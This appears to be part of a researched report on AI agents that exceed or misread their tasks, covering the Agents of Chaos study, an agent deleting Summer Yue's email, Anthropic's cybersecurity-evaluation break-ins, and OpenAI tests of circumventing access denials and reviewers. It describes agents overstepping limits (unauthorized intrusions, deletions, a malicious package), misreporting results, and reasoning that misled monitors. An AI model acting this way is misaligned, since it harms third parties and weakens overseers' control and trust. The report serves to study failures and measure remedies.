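The strongest objection is that many tasks can't be planned before the agent has read anything. If the owner says, "Do whatever the customers need," the right actions depend on what strangers have written. The same is true when an agent explores an unfamiliar website or works out why a command failed. A shell makes planning harder because one command can combine data from many places, and someone has to write rules for what may happen next. If the rules are too strict, the agent will keep asking for approval, and people approve most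 requests.

These designs are also mainly for developers. Willison notes that they don't help users who combine tools themselves, and advises those users to avoid meeting all three conditions at once. The shop owner could use one agent to read strangers' email and a second to work with the documents. The first agent would have no access to documents and no way to send anything. But the second agent shouldn't read the first one's summary, which might repeat the hidden instructions. It would be safer to pass on only a few fields in a fixed format, such as a product number and a quantity, and have an ordinary program check them first.

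## Agents that exceed or misread their task

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with what it reads. Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear out an old project folder, and the agent deletes the only signed copy of a contract. This could have happened in four ways.

The request may have been unclear, because the employee meant only the drafts but didn't say so. The agent may have lost an instruction, such as a rule to list the files before deleting any. It may have wrongly believed, for instance, that the folder was a backup. Or it may have knowingly exceeded a limit. A clearer request would not have helped if the company's system had blocked deletion of the contract because of a lawsuit, and the agent had read that notice and found another way to delete the file.

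The missing contract looks the same in all four cases, so finding the cause requires a record of what the agent had read before it acted.

### Unclear requests

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email, an unrestricted shell and a place in a group chat. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

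One researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped the email setup on its machine, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

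An approval step did not prevent this, because Ash asked for approval from the person who had made the request rather than from the owner, who had something to lose.

In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file for changes. The researcher did not say when to stop, and Ash started two background programs that would run forever and announced "Setup Complete!" A researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and they kept doing so for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, so the cost was trivial, but programs that never end can accumulate on an always-on machine.

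These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because many of the researchers were deliberately trying to break the agents and the paper gives no failure rates. The agents also refused some improper requests. One, for example, repeatedly refused to forge an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues distinguish failures that better engineering could fix, such as a missing tool, from those that may require a different design. They argue that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

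### A lost instruction

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and had told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down the agent's processes.

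Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, while Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. All three rely on what Yue posted.

Yue said that compaction had dropped the instruction to wait. The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was much larger and filled the context window. Her explanation is plausible, since Wang and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in an experiment. But a missing rule does not fully explain why an agent that was supposed to make suggestions began deleting emails. The summary may also have blurred the request, or another instruction may have encouraged the agent to act. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents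 the keys to her emails*, Yue had removed the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files but might have missed one.

International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later wrote of the rule, "I violated it". This is only weak evidence that the rule was still in the agent's context when it deleted the emails, because the agent was replying to a complaint that it had acted without approval.

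Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was a sensible precaution, but it was too small to trigger the problem.

### Four break-ins during security tests

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had accessed three organizations' systems without authorization. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and gave a less reassuring explanation.

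All four happened in exercises, built by the same outside company, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it described the situation |
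|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, then entered a company's database | As a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, then broke into an unrelated organization's system | As a replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
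| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, then entered an outside system and read personal information | As part of the exercise |

Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now says it should not have used the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

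Two experiments with Mythos 5 support this. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had made that judgment about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet.

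Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the exercise. The models' answers to questions were less straightforward. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

Outside critics have focused on the reversal. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a blog post by the company noze, points out that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case. Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' behavior, and its staff could not check every verdict. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

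### Going past a known limit

Agents doing office work can also ignore limits, usually with less at stake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model doing professional work runs into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

In a related test, an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by attempting something very similar, while Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them.

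In a broader test, OpenAI put the models in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. It made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, but each had a safe solution. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must ask the user before acting. Users get the policy by default.

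| Unwanted outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

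Astra's rates are much lower, but OpenAI warns that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model will respect every limit elsewhere. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI employees' programming work, Astra still occasionally used privileged access without clear approval.

### When several agents share a task

Each agent in a team can do its own part correctly while none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. Both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

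The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test covered 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which at $4,000 each comes to $1,080 per patient before anyone else's care is counted. The experiment therefore measured how agents balanced safety against cost.

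With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The pattern did not hold on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

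Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it would miss patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The model that labeled them had access to each run's outcome, which could have inflated this figure, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

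Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety raised the sepsis detection rate by about 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Having the manager write down the safety requirements raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

Low cost was also a stated goal, so the teams did not disobey anyone. But a company that has tested a single agent can't assume that a team of the same agents will balance its goals in the same way.

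### Faulty software or poor judgment

Many of these failures look like ordinary faults in software and supervision. Compaction apparently dropped Yue's rule, someone left a test network open, and Ash lacked a basic tool. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command to do so didn't work. On this view, developers need to fix the software and supervise agents more closely.

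The other view is that a sensible person in the same position would have stopped, so the failures show a problem with the models' judgment or even their aims. Anthropic moved toward this view between July and September.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. If they keep the software the same and switch models, a large difference in behavior suggests that the model is the cause. Anthropic roughly followed this method in a simulated version of the security exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The conditions were not identical because an AI auditor adapted the simulation as it went, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

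Another case counts against a purely technical explanation, because the model's internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and that the model took unauthorized actions online.

The faulty exercise also contributed to the internal research model's behavior. When Anthropic replayed the run with the same model and a working way to give up without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

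The same method could show why Yue's agent deleted the emails. An investigator could restore the missing rule to the shortened record and see whether the agent then asked before deleting. If it did, the missing rule would be enough to explain the deletion. If it deleted the emails anyway, the model's judgment would be at fault.

The evidence of poor judgment is strong for Mythos 5, which carried on even when it acknowledged that the internet might be real. Anthropic's system card for the model had already reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware of overstepping. There is much less evidence of separate aims. A model with its own aims would probably sometimes act against its task or hide what it had done, and Anthropic found neither in the four incidents.

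This evidence may become harder to gather. Much of it comes from the reasoning that models write as they work, and OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

### Remedies with measured effects

Clearly stating a limit can be very effective at keeping an agent within its task, especially when the agent has just read it. Anthropic replayed points near Mythos 5's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Having the harness repeat a rule just before a risky action should therefore work better than having the user state it once.

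Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission. In replays, it accessed or attacked the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to about 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

**Automatic review** also helps, especially with weaker models. The developer site Tenten reports that in an OpenAI test of computer use, review lowered the rate of unintended behavior from 22.0% to 4.3% for Sol and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

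The agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. A different Anthropic monitor, which could read that reasoning, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. This supports the design of Claude Code's reviewer, which never receives the agent's explanations.

**Training** also has a measured effect, although it can conflict with what users like. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle instead of working around it. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, which scored biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, a version with a wider range of such training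 averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

None of these experiments measured the effect of narrower access or an undo function. But if Yue's agent had been able to read email but not delete it, losing the instruction would not have harmed the inbox.

With the confirmation policy in place, Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's workplace test. Nearly all of its remaining failures were unauthorized transactions, leaked data and unapproved messages, so an undo function would probably have done little about them.
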